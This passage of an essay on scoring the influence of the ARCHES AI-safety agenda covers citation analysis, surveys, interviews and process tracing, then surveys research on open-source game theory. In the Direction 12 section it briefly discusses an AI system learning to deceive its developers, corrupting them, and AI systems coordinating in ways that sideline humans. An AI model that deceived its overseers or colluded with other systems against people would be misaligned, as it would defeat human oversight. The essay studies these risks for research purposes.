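But people at CHAI could have known the ideas long before ARCHES was published. In his November 2020 forum post, *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, Critch says he had spent two years thinking about and writing ARCHES. He may have discussed it with Russell or shown colleagues a draft. He could also have learned about problems of this kind from colleagues who were already working on them.

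Earlier work at Berkeley would also have been enough to prompt the July paper. Russell and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who both co-wrote it, had also co-written the 2016 paper on assistance games. Hadfield-Menell also co-wrote a 2019 paper about a robot that learns from one person's repeated choices, which the July paper describes as a similar setting. Extending either earlier paper from one person to several is an obvious next step.

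The July paper cites 26 works, and neither ARCHES nor anything else by Critch is among them. Critch is the sequel's second author and obviously knew ARCHES existed, but the sequel's 30 references don't include it or any of his other work either. The omission from the July paper is therefore only weak evidence that the team didn't know ARCHES or found it irrelevant.

The most likely reason is that technical papers cite the methods and theorems they use, and ARCHES supplied neither. Nineteen of the sequel's references also appear in the July paper, including the 2016 paper on assistance games, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and a 1978 paper by Gibbard. The introduction barely changed after Critch joined. Both versions say that real systems don't fit the pattern of one human and one AI, and give recommendation systems, autonomous vehicles and parole algorithms as examples. Neither calls the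 problem "multi/single" or describes it as delegation.

A paper on this topic at this time is therefore roughly what we would expect whether the team took up an idea from a draft of ARCHES, absorbed the same discussions at CHAI as Critch did, or simply extended the 2016 game. The second possibility would count as convergence independent of ARCHES, because the discussions would have happened without the report, but it wouldn't show that the team had reached the idea independently of Critch.

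### Three more papers on similar problems

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, an agenda by Allan Dafoe and others, thanks Critch for his input but cites ARCHES only in a footnote, where one sentence describes it as a recent agenda from the AI safety community that partly emphasises cooperation. A coder would record this citation as general background.

The agenda's scheme is closer to ARCHES than the footnote suggests. It distinguishes "vertical" coordination, between a person and the machine working for them, from "horizontal" coordination, among several parties whose preferences all count. This is roughly the distinction in ARCHES between single/single delegation and problems with several stakeholders. But the agenda's title page dates its first draft to August 2019, nine months before ARCHES came out, so the published report can't have been its starting point. Critch was already writing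 ARCHES by then, though, and could have talked to the authors. He has also borrowed from them. In a later comment under his November 2020 post, he credits Dafoe and his co-authors with the term "structural risk" and calls it a helpful framing.

*Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (2024) is about several people who each rely on their own machine. In its opening example, two self-driving cars choose between a motorway, worth 6 to each car, and a beach road, worth 2. If both take the motorway, congestion reduces its value to 3. Each car does better on the motorway whatever the other does, so both take it, even though the average would be 4 if one took the beach road. Sourbut and colleagues prove that the loss in such games can be nearly as large as the whole range of possible outcomes, even if every machine competently pursues exactly what its owner wants.

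This is multi/multi delegation, and it is close to Direction 29, human-compatible equilibria. The paper doesn't cite ARCHES, but it does cite *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, which cites ARCHES. It also cites a chapter Critch co-wrote, but as an example of research on one person and one machine. The authors say they had space for only a few examples on each topic, so the absence of ARCHES is weak evidence that they hadn't read it.

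One of those authors, Lewis Hammond, then led a much larger project, *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), which sorts the possible failures of groups of AI systems into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. In one experiment, two language models had to make way for an emergency vehicle. One was trained on American rules, under which drivers pull over to the right, and the other on Indian rules, under which they pull over to the left. They failed in 31 of 40 trials, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training.

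The report cites ARCHES at least twice, though neither Critch nor Krueger is among its 44 authors. The first citation is one of five supporting the point that agents aligned with different people can still come into conflict. Another of the five is the paper by Sourbut and colleagues, in which Hammond had helped to formalise that point a year earlier without citing ARCHES. By 2025 he was crediting ARCHES with it. He may have read ARCHES in between, or he may have known it already and lacked room to cite it.

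In the second citation, Hammond and colleagues say that ARCHES and *TASRA* frame catastrophic risks in terms of delegation and responsibility. Hammond and colleagues want more concrete examples on a more modest scale. They mention delegation but none of the four categories, so a coder would put this passage with other definitions and terms. They name a 2019 paper by David Manheim, not ARCHES, as the work most similar to theirs.

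| Paper | Closest ARCHES category | Mention of ARCHES |
|---|---|---|
| Fickinger and colleagues, July 2020 | Multi/single | None |
| Fickinger and colleagues, December 2020 | Multi/single | None, though Critch is an author |
| *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, 2020 | Multi/multi | One sentence in a footnote |
| Sourbut and colleagues, 2024 | Multi/multi | None |
| Hammond and colleagues, 2025 | Single/multi and multi/multi | At least two passages |

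### Merton's two explanations

In *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery* (1961), Robert Merton, the sociologist who coined "obliteration by incorporation", argued that several people often make the same discovery independently at about the same time, as Newton and Leibniz did with calculus. He thought this was the normal pattern in science. Even when a discovery seems to have a single author, other people were often close to making it, and some gave up when they saw that somebody had published first. On this view, once the necessary knowledge is available and enough people care about a problem, somebody will probably solve it.

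Around 2020, at least five sets of authors called attention to similar problems of cooperation among AI systems within about two years. The footnote in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* lists ARCHES alongside a September 2020 workshop announcement by some of the agenda's own authors and a November 2020 paper, "Artificial Intelligence and Cooperation". Hammond and colleagues also cite Manheim's 2019 paper and a 2020 agenda by Jesse Clifton on cooperation and conflict. Some of these authors knew each other, so their work wasn't fully independent, but it would be hard to argue that the subject needed ARCHES.

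In simultaneous discovery, later authors owe the earlier one nothing, whereas in obliteration by incorporation they owe so much that they no longer notice, as when an engineer uses calculus without citing Newton or Leibniz. In both cases, the later paper matches an earlier idea without citing it. A scorer who treated every uncited match as simultaneous discovery would miss the most successful ideas, but treating them all as obliteration could give ARCHES credit for much of the research on multi-agent systems.

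The order of citations can help distinguish obliteration from simultaneous discovery. An idea that is being absorbed should attract explicit citations at first and lose them later, even as more people use it. Simultaneous discovery doesn't require that early period of citation. The five papers here show no clear order. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* cited ARCHES in 2020 and Sourbut and colleagues didn't in 2024, which fits obliteration. But the two papers on assistance games didn't cite it in 2020, and Hammond and colleagues did in 2025. In any case, with about 44 citations, ARCHES is unlikely to be so well known that people no longer cite it.

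Obliteration could still happen within one research centre. If people at CHAI had discussed problems involving several stakeholders for years, they might have considered those problems common knowledge that needed no citation. Critch's own paper cites none of his work, which is compatible with this.

### Drafts and shared references

Dated documents are the best way to narrow the possibilities. For the July paper, a scorer could look for the version submitted to the workshop, the history of the code, and any project proposal or slides. A proposal from 2019 for an assistance game with several people would show that the published ARCHES wasn't needed for the paper. If that proposal used the heading "multi/single", that would suggest that the idea, or at least its name, came through Critch.

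Comparing versions of a paper can also show what each new author might have added. The July paper already has the game with several people, the application of Gibbard's theorem and what people lose by lying. The December version adds the word "collegial" for games in which people do enough of the useful work themselves, and a discussion of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that pranksters taught to make racist comments in 2016. Critch may have contributed either, but the basic idea was in print before he became a coauthor. The same comparison would help with *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*. Its August 2019 draft might already contain the distinction between vertical and horizontal coordination, or the authors might have added it after talking to Critch.

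Information scientists call two papers "bibliographically coupled" when they cite the same works. The July and December papers together cite 37 different works and share 19 of them, or 51%. An overlap this high would show that the papers were related even if nobody knew who wrote them.

Comparing either paper with ARCHES is less useful, because the references they share are mostly ones that everybody in the field cites. ARCHES also discusses the 2016 assistance game, under Direction 6, preference learning, but so did many other papers by 2020. A shared reference to an obscure source, such as Critch's 2017 work on sharing control of one system, would be better evidence of a debt to ARCHES, but neither paper on assistance games cites that work. A misprint copied from the ARCHES reference list would be stronger evidence still, since two teams are unlikely to make the same mistake independently.

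### Measuring influence from the text

Aaron Gerow and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring Discursive Influence Across Scholarship*, estimated influence from the words that papers use. Their statistical model sorts a collection of documents into topics and tracks how each topic's vocabulary changes over time. A paper scores highly if later papers on its topic came to use words as it did. They applied the model to several collections, including about 500,000 abstracts from a century of physics research. The scores helped predict citations but sometimes differed from them. For example, citations seemed to understate the influence of work that was ahead of its time.

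Comparing the wording of papers from before and after 2020 would pick up influence that leaves no citation, including obliteration. A scorer would need the full text of several thousand papers on AI safety and multi-agent systems. If references to people "delegating" to AI systems appeared more often in the later papers, ARCHES would get some of the credit.

A paper can be early without being influential. If "delegation" became more common because companies started selling AI agents that carry out tasks, every 2020 paper that used the word would score well, and ARCHES might do so even if nobody had read it. The model can't directly distinguish a paper that influenced later work from one that only anticipated it.

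Scoring the rival agendas of 2019 and 2020 in the same way would help show whether later authors adopted the wording of ARCHES. If they did, ARCHES should score higher than Manheim's paper or Clifton's agenda on the features that only it has, such as the division into comprehension, instruction and control. If all the agendas scored about equally, the most likely explanation would be a general change in the field. The scorer should also leave out papers by Critch, Krueger and their co-authors, who would probably keep using the same vocabulary.

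### Growth against a baseline

The methods above deal with individual papers. A scorer could also ask whether a topic grew faster after ARCHES than it would have without it, which requires a forecast based on earlier growth.

In an invented example, researchers published 100 papers on a topic in 2018, 150 in 2019 and 225 in 2020, so the number grew by a factor of 1.5 each year. Three more years at that rate would give 225 × 1.5³, or about 759 papers in 2023. If 800 appear, the yearly count has more than tripled since ARCHES came out, but the earlier trend accounts for all but at most 41 of those papers, and ARCHES is only one possible explanation for the rest.

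Even those 41 papers above the forecast may not be meaningful. If papers appeared independently at a steady average rate, a count of around 759 would typically vary by about 28 from chance alone. The forecast is also very sensitive to the assumed growth rate. If the number of papers grew by a factor of 1.45 a year, the forecast would be 686, and the topic would have exceeded it by 114. With a factor of 1.55, the forecast would be 838, and the topic would have fallen short by 38. Three years of data are not enough to distinguish these rates with much confidence.

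The scorer also has to decide which papers belong to the topic. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* describes an analysis that sorted papers on multi-agent systems by keywords such as "chess", "social dilemma" and "coalitional", and calls the result a rough proxy. Keywords are even less reliable when the vocabulary changes over time. By 2025, "multi-agent" often meant several copies of a language model working on one task, a meaning few authors would have had in mind in 2018.

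The language-model boom is the bigger problem for any forecast that starts in 2020. After the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, far more people started working on AI, and experiments with several agents became much easier to run. Researchers could set up a negotiation between two language models in an afternoon, without first training an agent for each side. If the boom doubled the number of papers on the invented topic in 2023, there would be about 1,519 of them. A forecast based on the old trend would miss some 760 of those papers, even if nobody had ever read ARCHES.

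Comparison topics can correct for some of this. ARCHES shouldn't discuss them, and they should have grown about as fast as the ARCHES topic before 2020 and benefited about as much from language models. Automatic translation and tools for writing software might work, although both had large commercial markets. If the comparison topics also ended up with twice as many papers as their earlier trends predicted, the scorer would double the forecast for the ARCHES topic to 1,519, which would leave no excess papers to explain.

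Around 20 comparison topics would be better than two or three. The scorer could make the same forecast for each and compare it with the actual numbers. If half of them beat their forecasts by more than the ARCHES topic did, the ARCHES topic's growth would be unremarkable. If the ARCHES topic beat its forecast by more than all 20 did, luck alone would produce that only about one time in 21, assuming the topics were otherwise alike. Finding 20 suitable topics would be hard, because the twenty-nine directions cover so much of AI research. Even a good result would not show that ARCHES was responsible, since the other agendas of 2019 and 2020 promoted many of the same topics.

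### What Critch expected to grow anyway

Critch's November 2020 post provides another kind of baseline. He scored, out of ten, how neglected each of ten research areas was in 2015 and 2020, and how neglected he expected it to be in 2030. The scores are meant to reflect technical progress, not "buzz". Five of the areas are relevant to the papers discussed here.

| Area | Neglect in 2015 | Neglect in 2020 | Expected neglect in 2030 |
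|---|---|---|---|
| Preference learning | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Multi-agent reinforcement learning | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Human-robot interaction | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Computational social choice | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Accountability in machine learning | 8 | 7 | 5 |

Critch, who co-wrote ARCHES, predicted at the time that multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several agents learn by trial and error while interacting, would go from fairly neglected to not neglected at all. Rapid growth there is therefore very weak evidence of the report's influence. A month later, *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* similarly observed that the field already seemed to be moving naturally towards games in which agents cooperate.

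Critch expected much less change in computational social choice, which studies how to combine people's preferences into decisions, so a surge of work there would have surprised him more and would be more worth investigating. A scorer should decide in advance how to classify papers. The July paper on assistance games, for example, could count as preference learning, human-robot interaction or computational social choice, and Critch had different expectations for each.

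The scores have other limitations as a baseline. They are subjective, they concern 2030, and nobody can convert a fall from 4 to 0 into a number of papers. They also describe existing research areas, which are much broader than the directions in ARCHES. Critch wrote the post almost six months after ARCHES came out, so he may have allowed for some effect of his own report. Among the areas where he expected little change, he addresses this only for agent foundations, which studies basic questions about what it means to be an agent. He didn't expect it to grow much in universities "by default", but thought posts like his might change that.

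In the 2020 Future of Life Institute podcast, Critch also discusses which safety problems he expects industry to solve without encouragement. If he named the same areas there as in the post, a scorer could be more confident that the post's table reflects a settled opinion and not just numbers that came to mind as he wrote.

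## What researchers say when asked what influenced them

A paper's wording and date cannot show why its authors chose the topic, so a scorer will eventually have to ask them. In *How status of research papers affects the way they are read*, Teplitskiy, Duede and colleagues (2022) asked 9,380 researchers about 17,154 works they had cited and found that just over half had little or no influence on their research.

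### What 9,380 researchers said about their references

In early 2018, the team emailed a survey to 63,049 corresponding authors on papers published in 2015, and about 15% completed it. Each author answered questions about two references from their own paper. The team had picked these cited works from 15 fields, from oncology to linguistics, and from every level of the citation rankings.

The main question was "How much did this reference influence the research choices in your paper?" Respondents chose from five answers, ranging from very minor to very major. A minor influence might have added a few sentences to the discussion. A major one affected something central, such as the choice of theory or method, and a very major one motivated the whole project. According to the study's supplementary information, some respondents saw the answers in reverse order, in case the order affected their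 choices.

With self-citations excluded, authors rated the influence of 53.6% of the works as minor or very minor and 17.6% as major or very major. "Very minor" was the lowest answer available, so we can't tell how many works had no influence at all.

Highly cited works were more likely to have had a major influence. The estimated chance was 6.2% for a work with one citation, 15.6% for one with 1,000 and 20.6% for one with 10,000. The same curve gives about 10% for a work with 44 citations, like ARCHES, which would mean it had a major influence on four or five of the papers citing it. The overall rate of 17.6% would give about eight. Both figures are rough guides at best, because AI wasn't among the 15 fields and people may cite research agendas for different reasons than they cite ordinary papers.

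Teplitskiy and colleagues consider citation counts a reasonable proxy for the influence of most papers, because in many fields new citations to works with up to 100 citations reflect broadly similar influence. The proxy is more helpful for comparing large groups of papers than for judging one. If each of ARCHES's 44 citations had a 10% chance of reflecting a major influence, anywhere from one to eight of them could easily do so.

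Bornmann and Leibel (2025), in *Citation accuracy, citation noise, and citation bias*, distinguish noise, the random scatter in what authors decide to cite, from bias, which pushes their decisions in one direction. Noise partly averages out over thousands of papers, but not over 44. Bornmann and Leibel also report a 2025 finding by other researchers that around half of the citations in Web of Science, the database Teplitskiy's team used, only provide background. That is close to the survey's result, although the method was different.

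### Newer surveys

Pandey, Kwon and Yu (2026), in *MUSES*, surveyed papers in 57 journals, asking each paper's corresponding author which earlier works had most directly inspired its central hypothesis or method. Authors could choose from up to eight of the paper's references and could also name other works. The survey received replies about 2,295 of 12,681 papers, or 18%.

For papers with complete reference lists, 10.6% of the works that authors named as inspirations weren't in those lists. The true share may be higher, since it is easier to tick a work on a form than to remember one the form doesn't list.

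They also found that, where the citing text was available, only 7.6% of the works named as inspirations had a passage that described building on them, compared with 1.8% of other works cited in the same papers. Such passages are therefore a sign of influence, but anyone who codes citation contexts will miss most of it by relying on them. A paper that cites ARCHES only as background could have drawn on it much more than the citing sentence suggests.

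Pandey and colleagues used an automatic classifier to label the passages, but its errors probably don't explain the gap. Two people checked a sample of 40 inspirations for which the classifier had found no passages about building on the work, and they found none either. The result may not hold for AI research, though, because only 4% of the cases came from computer science and mathematics.

In *ScholarCatalyst*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) surveyed people closer to the likely readers of ARCHES. They asked 184 lead authors in computer science and AI which earlier papers "did or could have" advanced the projects behind 207 of their recent papers. The words "could have" would ruin a study of ARCHES, because researchers could credit Direction 10 even if they hadn't heard of it during their project. Respondents did credit some papers that they hadn't come across at the time.

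Still, the earlier papers that authors in the study credited were no more similar to their research questions than related papers they rejected. So once a scorer has found a paper on the same subject as a direction, a closer match may be little further evidence that ARCHES influenced the paper.

### Whom to ask about ARCHES

So few papers cite ARCHES that the scorer should contact all their authors, apart from Critch and Krueger. At the 2018 survey's completion rate, 44 emails would bring six or seven replies, so it would be better to approach people personally and offer a short interview. The scorer should also find out which author added the reference, because people in the 2018 survey reported less influence from references that a co-author had added.

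The second group consists of authors who worked on a matching direction without citing ARCHES. The scorer should choose interviewees at random from papers on several directions, some popular and some obscure. If 60 interviewees all reported no influence, up to about 5% of the whole group could still have been influenced. The group could be very large, and 5% of 1,000 authors would be 50 people, more than the number of papers that cite ARCHES. It therefore makes sense to interview more people who worked on obscure directions, where an outside prompt is more likely to have mattered.

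Funders and supervisors are the third group. One of their decisions can start several projects, and the researchers who carry them out may never learn where the topic came from. The scorer could list the calls for proposals and student projects since 2020 that match a direction, then ask whoever chose each topic. The scorer should interview supervisors and students separately, so that neither adjusts their story to fit the other's.

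The scorer should record whether each person had worked near Critch or Krueger. *Being Together in Place as a Catalyst for Scientific Advance* (2021), which used the same measure of influence, found that physical distance mattered most when it was close to zero. Someone who worked down the corridor from either of them could have picked up an idea from ARCHES in conversation.

Critch and Krueger could also check whether the citing papers describe ARCHES correctly. Wakeling, Paramita and Pinfield (2025), in *How do authors perceive the way their work is cited?*, asked authors to do this for citations of their own work. According to Bornmann and Leibel, most studies of citation accuracy, including Wakeling et al.'s, find errors in 10% to 20% of citations. At that rate, between four and nine of the citations of ARCHES would contain errors.

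### The questions in order

The invitation should describe a study of how AI research projects begin, without mentioning ARCHES. The interviewer can explain the full purpose at the end and let people withdraw their answers. The questions could be:

1. When did you start this project, and what were you working on before?
2. How did you choose the topic, and what else did you consider?
3. Which people, papers, talks or funding opportunities affected your choice?
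4. Do you have any emails, notes, proposals or drafts from that time?
5. Which of the documents on this list did you know about before you chose the topic, and how did you know about them?
6. What, if anything, did you take from each of them?
7. If this document had never come out, what would you have worked on?
8. Who else was involved in the decision, including anyone who has since left the field?

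The list in question 5 should include ARCHES, several other research agendas and one invented title. Anyone who claims to have read the invented one probably overstates their reading in general. The interviewer should ask whether people read ARCHES itself, read a summary or heard a podcast, since many people, including some who cite it, learned about it second-hand. In a small survey reported in *GhostCite* (2026), 13 of 94 researchers agreed that it is acceptable to cite a paper based on an AI summary without reading the original.

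Someone who mentions ARCHES in answer to question 3 provides much better evidence than someone who first mentions it after seeing the list. The interviewer should ask question 7 about every agenda the person knew, so that ARCHES doesn't stand out. "Something else" isn't a sufficient answer to question 7, because the person might have done the same project a year later or studied the same topic with a different method, and these imply very different amounts of influence.

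Funders and supervisors can answer the same questions about a particular call for proposals or student project.

### Why the answers might be wrong

The 2018 survey asked people about papers published three years earlier, whereas ARCHES is now six years old. Someone who has since learned to call their work "multi/multi" may sincerely remember thinking of it that way from the start. Documents from the time are the best remedy. After question 5, the interviewer could ask people to search their old emails for "Critch" or "ARCHES" and to check the dates of any drafts. Finding nothing doesn't rule out influence, because people delete emails and discuss ideas in person.

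People may also credit ARCHES out of courtesy. AI safety is a small field, and some respondents will know Critch or Krueger or hope to work with them. In *A Probe into Causes of Non-citation Based on Survey Data* (2015), about 26% of researchers said they would cite people to maintain good relationships in their field. But purely social citations seem to be rare. *What Do Citation Counts Measure?* (2019) describes a study of 32 French chemists in which only 20 of 1,410 references were purely social. So courtesy may more often be an additional reason to cite a work than the only one.

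An interviewer from outside the field, with no ties to either author, could promise confidentiality and ask for the specific passage that mattered. Teplitskiy and colleagues tested for prestige bias by showing some respondents how often others had cited each work. This lowered their ratings of the quality of less-cited works but didn't measurably change how much influence they reported. The result is reassuring about prestige bias, but it is weak evidence about whether respondents would overstate influence out of politeness towards two particular people. The effect on quality ratings is a reason not to mention ARCHES's citation count during the interview.

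Some researchers will have the opposite bias and prefer to think that an idea was their own. An outside interviewer won't help much with this, but old emails and drafts might.

The people who left the field are the hardest to reach. Some may have started a project because of ARCHES, failed to get results and taken a job elsewhere. A sample drawn from published papers or the current staff of AI safety organisations would miss them. The scorer could instead use lists of students, grant recipients and workshop participants from 2020 to 2022, and the names people give in answer to question 8. A few written questions may get more replies than an interview request.

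The report of the results should also show how much the missing answers could change them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 24 of 40 people reply and 3 of them say they wouldn't have done their project without ARCHES. If everyone who replied was right, the true number is between 3 and 19. Pandey and colleagues similarly treated a missing reply as unknown, not as a sign that a work had no influence.

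### Turning interviews into a graded claim

Evaluators of research programmes often have to combine interviews with documents. One way is process tracing, in which they break a claim of influence into steps and look for evidence of each. Beach and Raimondo (2025), in *Process-Tracing Methods in Program Evaluation*, recommend stating who acted at each step, what they did and why the previous step would have led them to do it.

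Their main example is an evaluation of whether a World Bank report had influenced policy in a middle-income country. A think tank in that country had reached similar conclusions, so a resemblance between the report and the new policy couldn't show that the report had influenced it. The evaluators first built a timeline from speeches, parliamentary decisions, news coverage and documents, and treated the report's influence as a hypothesis to test. A scorer would have the same problem with a researcher who had read both ARCHES and another agenda on the same subject.

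In *Understanding Process Tracing*, Collier describes four tests for such evidence. The examples in the table apply them to the claim that ARCHES led a team to choose its topic.

| Test | If the claim passes | If it fails | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | It becomes slightly more plausible | It becomes slightly less plausible | The team's paper cites ARCHES |
| Hoop | It remains possible | It is false | Someone involved had come across the idea from ARCHES before the team chose the topic |
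| Smoking gun | It has strong support | It becomes somewhat less plausible | A dated email suggests changing topics because of ARCHES |
| Doubly decisive | It is true and its rivals are false | It is false | A complete record of the decision shows whether ARCHES was the only source of the topic |

Evaluators rarely have doubly decisive evidence, as BetterEvaluation notes in its guidance on these tests. Hoop tests also depend on the reliability of the evidence, so the claim doesn't fail merely because a researcher doesn't remember hearing about ARCHES.

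Contribution analysis is a related method for outcomes with several causes. The evaluator sets out how a programme was supposed to have an effect, checks each step and the other possible explanations, and judges whether the programme played a part. BetterEvaluation describes a study by Thomas Delahais and Jacques Toulemonde that combined the two methods to examine how two research centres had affected forestry in the Congo Basin. They traced five routes separately, including "framing", in which the centres supplied concepts for understanding forest problems, and "solutions", in which they tried out practices that others could adopt. A scorer could likewise trace and grade framing influence and direction-level uptake separately.

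ARCHES can contribute to a project that would have gone ahead without it, as when a researcher read two agendas and either would have been enough. The answer to question 7 is therefore essential for judging direction-level uptake.

| Grade of uptake | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Ruled out | The team chose the topic before anyone involved could have known the ideas in ARCHES |
| Possible | Someone knew of ARCHES in time, but only a citation or a recollection connects it to the choice |
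| Probable | Documents from the time connect ARCHES to the choice, but something else might have led to the same project |
| Strong | Documents from the time show that ARCHES changed the choice, and the evidence counts against the likely alternatives |

### An invented example, from reading to paper

Suppose a doctoral student called Mara published a paper in 2022 on Direction 18, purpose inheritance, that doesn't cite ARCHES. Mara, her supervisor and all the documents in this example are invented.

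| Date | What happened | Why | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2020 | Mara read the part of ARCHES on Direction 18 | A friend had sent her a summary of the twenty-nine directions | The friend's message |
| September 2020 | She asked to drop her planned project on game-playing agents | She thought nobody had tested purpose inheritance | An email to her supervisor that names ARCHES |
| November 2020 | Her supervisor applied for a grant | Mara's idea suited a scheme for new topics | A first draft that cites ARCHES and a final version that omits it to save space |
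| June 2022 | They published an experiment on whether agents pass on their own limits to agents they create | The grant had paid for the work | The paper and the grant report |

The friend's message passes the hoop test because it shows that Mara could have known about the idea before she chose her topic. Her email is close to smoking-gun evidence. The scorer then checks for other explanations, but neither her supervisor's earlier grant applications nor the other agendas she had read mention the topic. Mara says she would otherwise have continued working on game-playing agents, which fits the email. The scorer gives a grade of strong, even though the paper adds nothing to the citation count for ARCHES.

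The chain has three links: the reading led to the choice of topic, the topic led to the grant, and the grant led to the paper. If the scorer were 90% sure of each link and the doubts were unrelated, the whole chain would have about a 73% chance of being right. The scorer would therefore do well to look for more evidence on the weakest link first.

If a 2019 grant application showed that the supervisor had proposed the same experiment, the grade for uptake would fall to probable at most. Mara's email would still explain why she took the experiment on, but another student might have done it without her, so ARCHES might have affected only who did the work and when.

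## Open-source equilibria, one direction scored by every method

Direction 12 of ARCHES, generative models of open-source equilibria, is about agents that can read each other's source code. An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no agent can do better by changing only its own. Critch and Krueger wanted researchers to work out, by proof or simulation, which equilibria arise when one agent can see some or all of another's inner workings. Critch had published on this subject before ARCHES and returned to it afterwards, so Direction 12 is good for comparing the scoring methods.

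### Why reading source code matters for control

Classical game theory assumes that players can think privately before they act. AI systems don't have this privacy from their developers, who can read their code, record their every internal state and run them in simulations. Critch and Krueger compare this to a case where Alice reads Bob's body language so well that she notices when he starts planning to deceive her. Bob then has a reason to change what he thinks as well as what he does.

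ARCHES puts this direction under single/single control because it concerns whether a powerful AI system could learn to deceive its own developers. ARCHES suggests that if it couldn't, knowing exactly why would be reassuring. It also asks whether a system could corrupt its developers merely by existing. Social media platforms may already do this mildly, by rewarding developers for updates that increase engagement, whether or not users benefit.

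Answers could also help with Direction 17, hierarchical human-in-the-loop learning, where one AI system might oversee others whose code it can read. But Critch and Krueger warned that methods for coordination among AI systems could be dangerous if nobody developed similar methods that include people, because humans might then lose their place in the economy.

### Cooperation between exact copies

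In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, use these payoffs:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | A gets 2, B gets 2 | A gets −1, B gets 3 |
| A defects | A gets 3, B gets −1 | A gets 0, B gets 0 |

Each player gets one point more by defecting, whatever the other does. Two rational players who choose independently will therefore both defect and get 0 each, although they would get 2 each if they both cooperated.

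Now suppose each player submits a program, and each program reads the other's code before it chooses. In 2004, the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz described a program that cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If both players submit this program, both get 2. If A switches to any other program, B's program defects, so A gets 0 at best. Neither player gains by switching, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium.

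This kind of cooperation is fragile because it depends on the programs' text, not their behaviour. If B's programmer renames a variable, the two programs still follow the same rule, but their texts no longer match, so both players get 0. Two companies that wrote their programs separately would almost never produce identical text.

### What Critch, Dennis and Russell proved

Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, studied programs that look for proofs about each other's behaviour instead of comparing text. One such program, DUPOC ("Defect Unless Proof of Cooperation"), searches all proofs up to a fixed length for a proof that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. No opponent can exploit DUPOC, because it cooperates only when it has proof that the opponent will too.

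Two copies of DUPOC cooperate with each other if the length limit is high enough, even though each seems to need the other to cooperate first. When Critch and colleagues put this case to about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty, around 95% guessed that the search would fail and both programs would defect.

Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, explains this. If a proof system can show that a statement is true whenever it is provable, then the system can prove the statement. "Both copies of DUPOC cooperate" meets this condition, because both programs would cooperate if they found a short enough proof of it. Such a proof therefore exists, and both programs find it. DUPOC also cooperates with many programs that aren't copies of it, so renaming a variable doesn't prevent cooperation.

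The opposite program, CUPOD, cooperates unless it finds proof that the other will defect. Two copies of CUPOD defect against each other, for the same reason that two copies of DUPOC cooperate, even though CUPOD looks more generous. Critch and colleagues also proved a version for programs that act partly at random. If each program cooperates 95% of the time once it has found its proof, both cooperate at least 90% of the time.

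They suggest that the results may apply to human institutions, such as companies that can read each other's bylaws. Before revealing its inner workings, an institution should adopt a policy like DUPOC's, which is to cooperate once it knows the other side will. Two institutions with a policy like CUPOD's might stop cooperating once they understood each other.

The paper covers only part of Direction 12. It is about two programs or institutions in similar positions, and it doesn't discuss a developer who reads an AI system's code or a system that tries to deceive a developer. None of its 75 references is to ARCHES. To show that others have called for research on cooperation between AI systems, it cites *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, which came out six months after ARCHES.

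### What came before ARCHES

Critch published the theorem behind these results in the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* in 2019, a year before ARCHES. The article's identifier contains "2017", so the journal probably had it well before 2019. The article extends Löb's theorem to proofs of limited length, and its title already includes the phrase "open-source game theory". Critch and Krueger cite it under Direction 12 for the finding that open-source agents can reach some equilibria that other agents can't. Critch and colleagues present the main lemma of their 2022 paper as a special case of a theorem in the 2019 article.

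Mihály Bárász and five co-authors had already used logic in this way in 2014 to show how programs with unlimited computing power could cooperate without being identical. Critch's 2019 article made this work for programs with limited computing power, the only kind anyone can build.

### What came after, and what it cites

In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) gave language models the code of 239 strategies for a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with a program that always cooperates. The best model was right 88% of the time with the strategies' names removed, and 84% with every name in the code scrambled.

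Models then wrote programs to play against each other and revised them after each match. The programs examined their opponents' code most in the first match and relied more on past moves later. In a simulation where successful types of agent spread, agents told to cooperate and agents told to deceive could each form a stable population in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but purely self-interested agents took over in a game about collecting coins.

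*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) similarly uses language models to interpret other agents' programs. Glass (2026), in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, replaces the programs with strategies written in ordinary prose. A language model reads both players' strategies and decides whether the player in charge shares a sum of money or keeps it. In a tournament of nine strategies, the one that shared only with those who would share in return came first, and the one that always kept the money came last. Both works start from Tennenholtz's idea. Glass points out that a language model can recognise a cooperative strategy even when it is worded differently, although it will sometimes misread one.

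Duclaux and colleagues continue the 2022 paper most directly. Critch and colleagues had conjectured that DUPOC would defect against CUPOD while CUPOD cooperated, but couldn't prove it. Duclaux and colleagues prove it for a proof system in which the symbols for cooperating and defecting are interchangeable. Swapping the symbols turns any proof into another of the same length, so the two programs must do opposite things. Since no opponent can exploit DUPOC, it must be the one that defects. Duclaux and colleagues also refute one of the worked examples in the 2022 paper.

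They then study programs with only partial information about each other. In their experiments, a program cooperates if it is confident enough that its opponent is of a suitable kind. When programs required 80% confidence, full cooperation wasn't an equilibrium at a transparency level of 0.47 on a scale from 0 to 1. At 0.48, every simulated population reached full cooperation. These results depend on an assumption about an unsolved problem in logic. Under the opposite assumption, high transparency still leads to full cooperation, but there is no single threshold.

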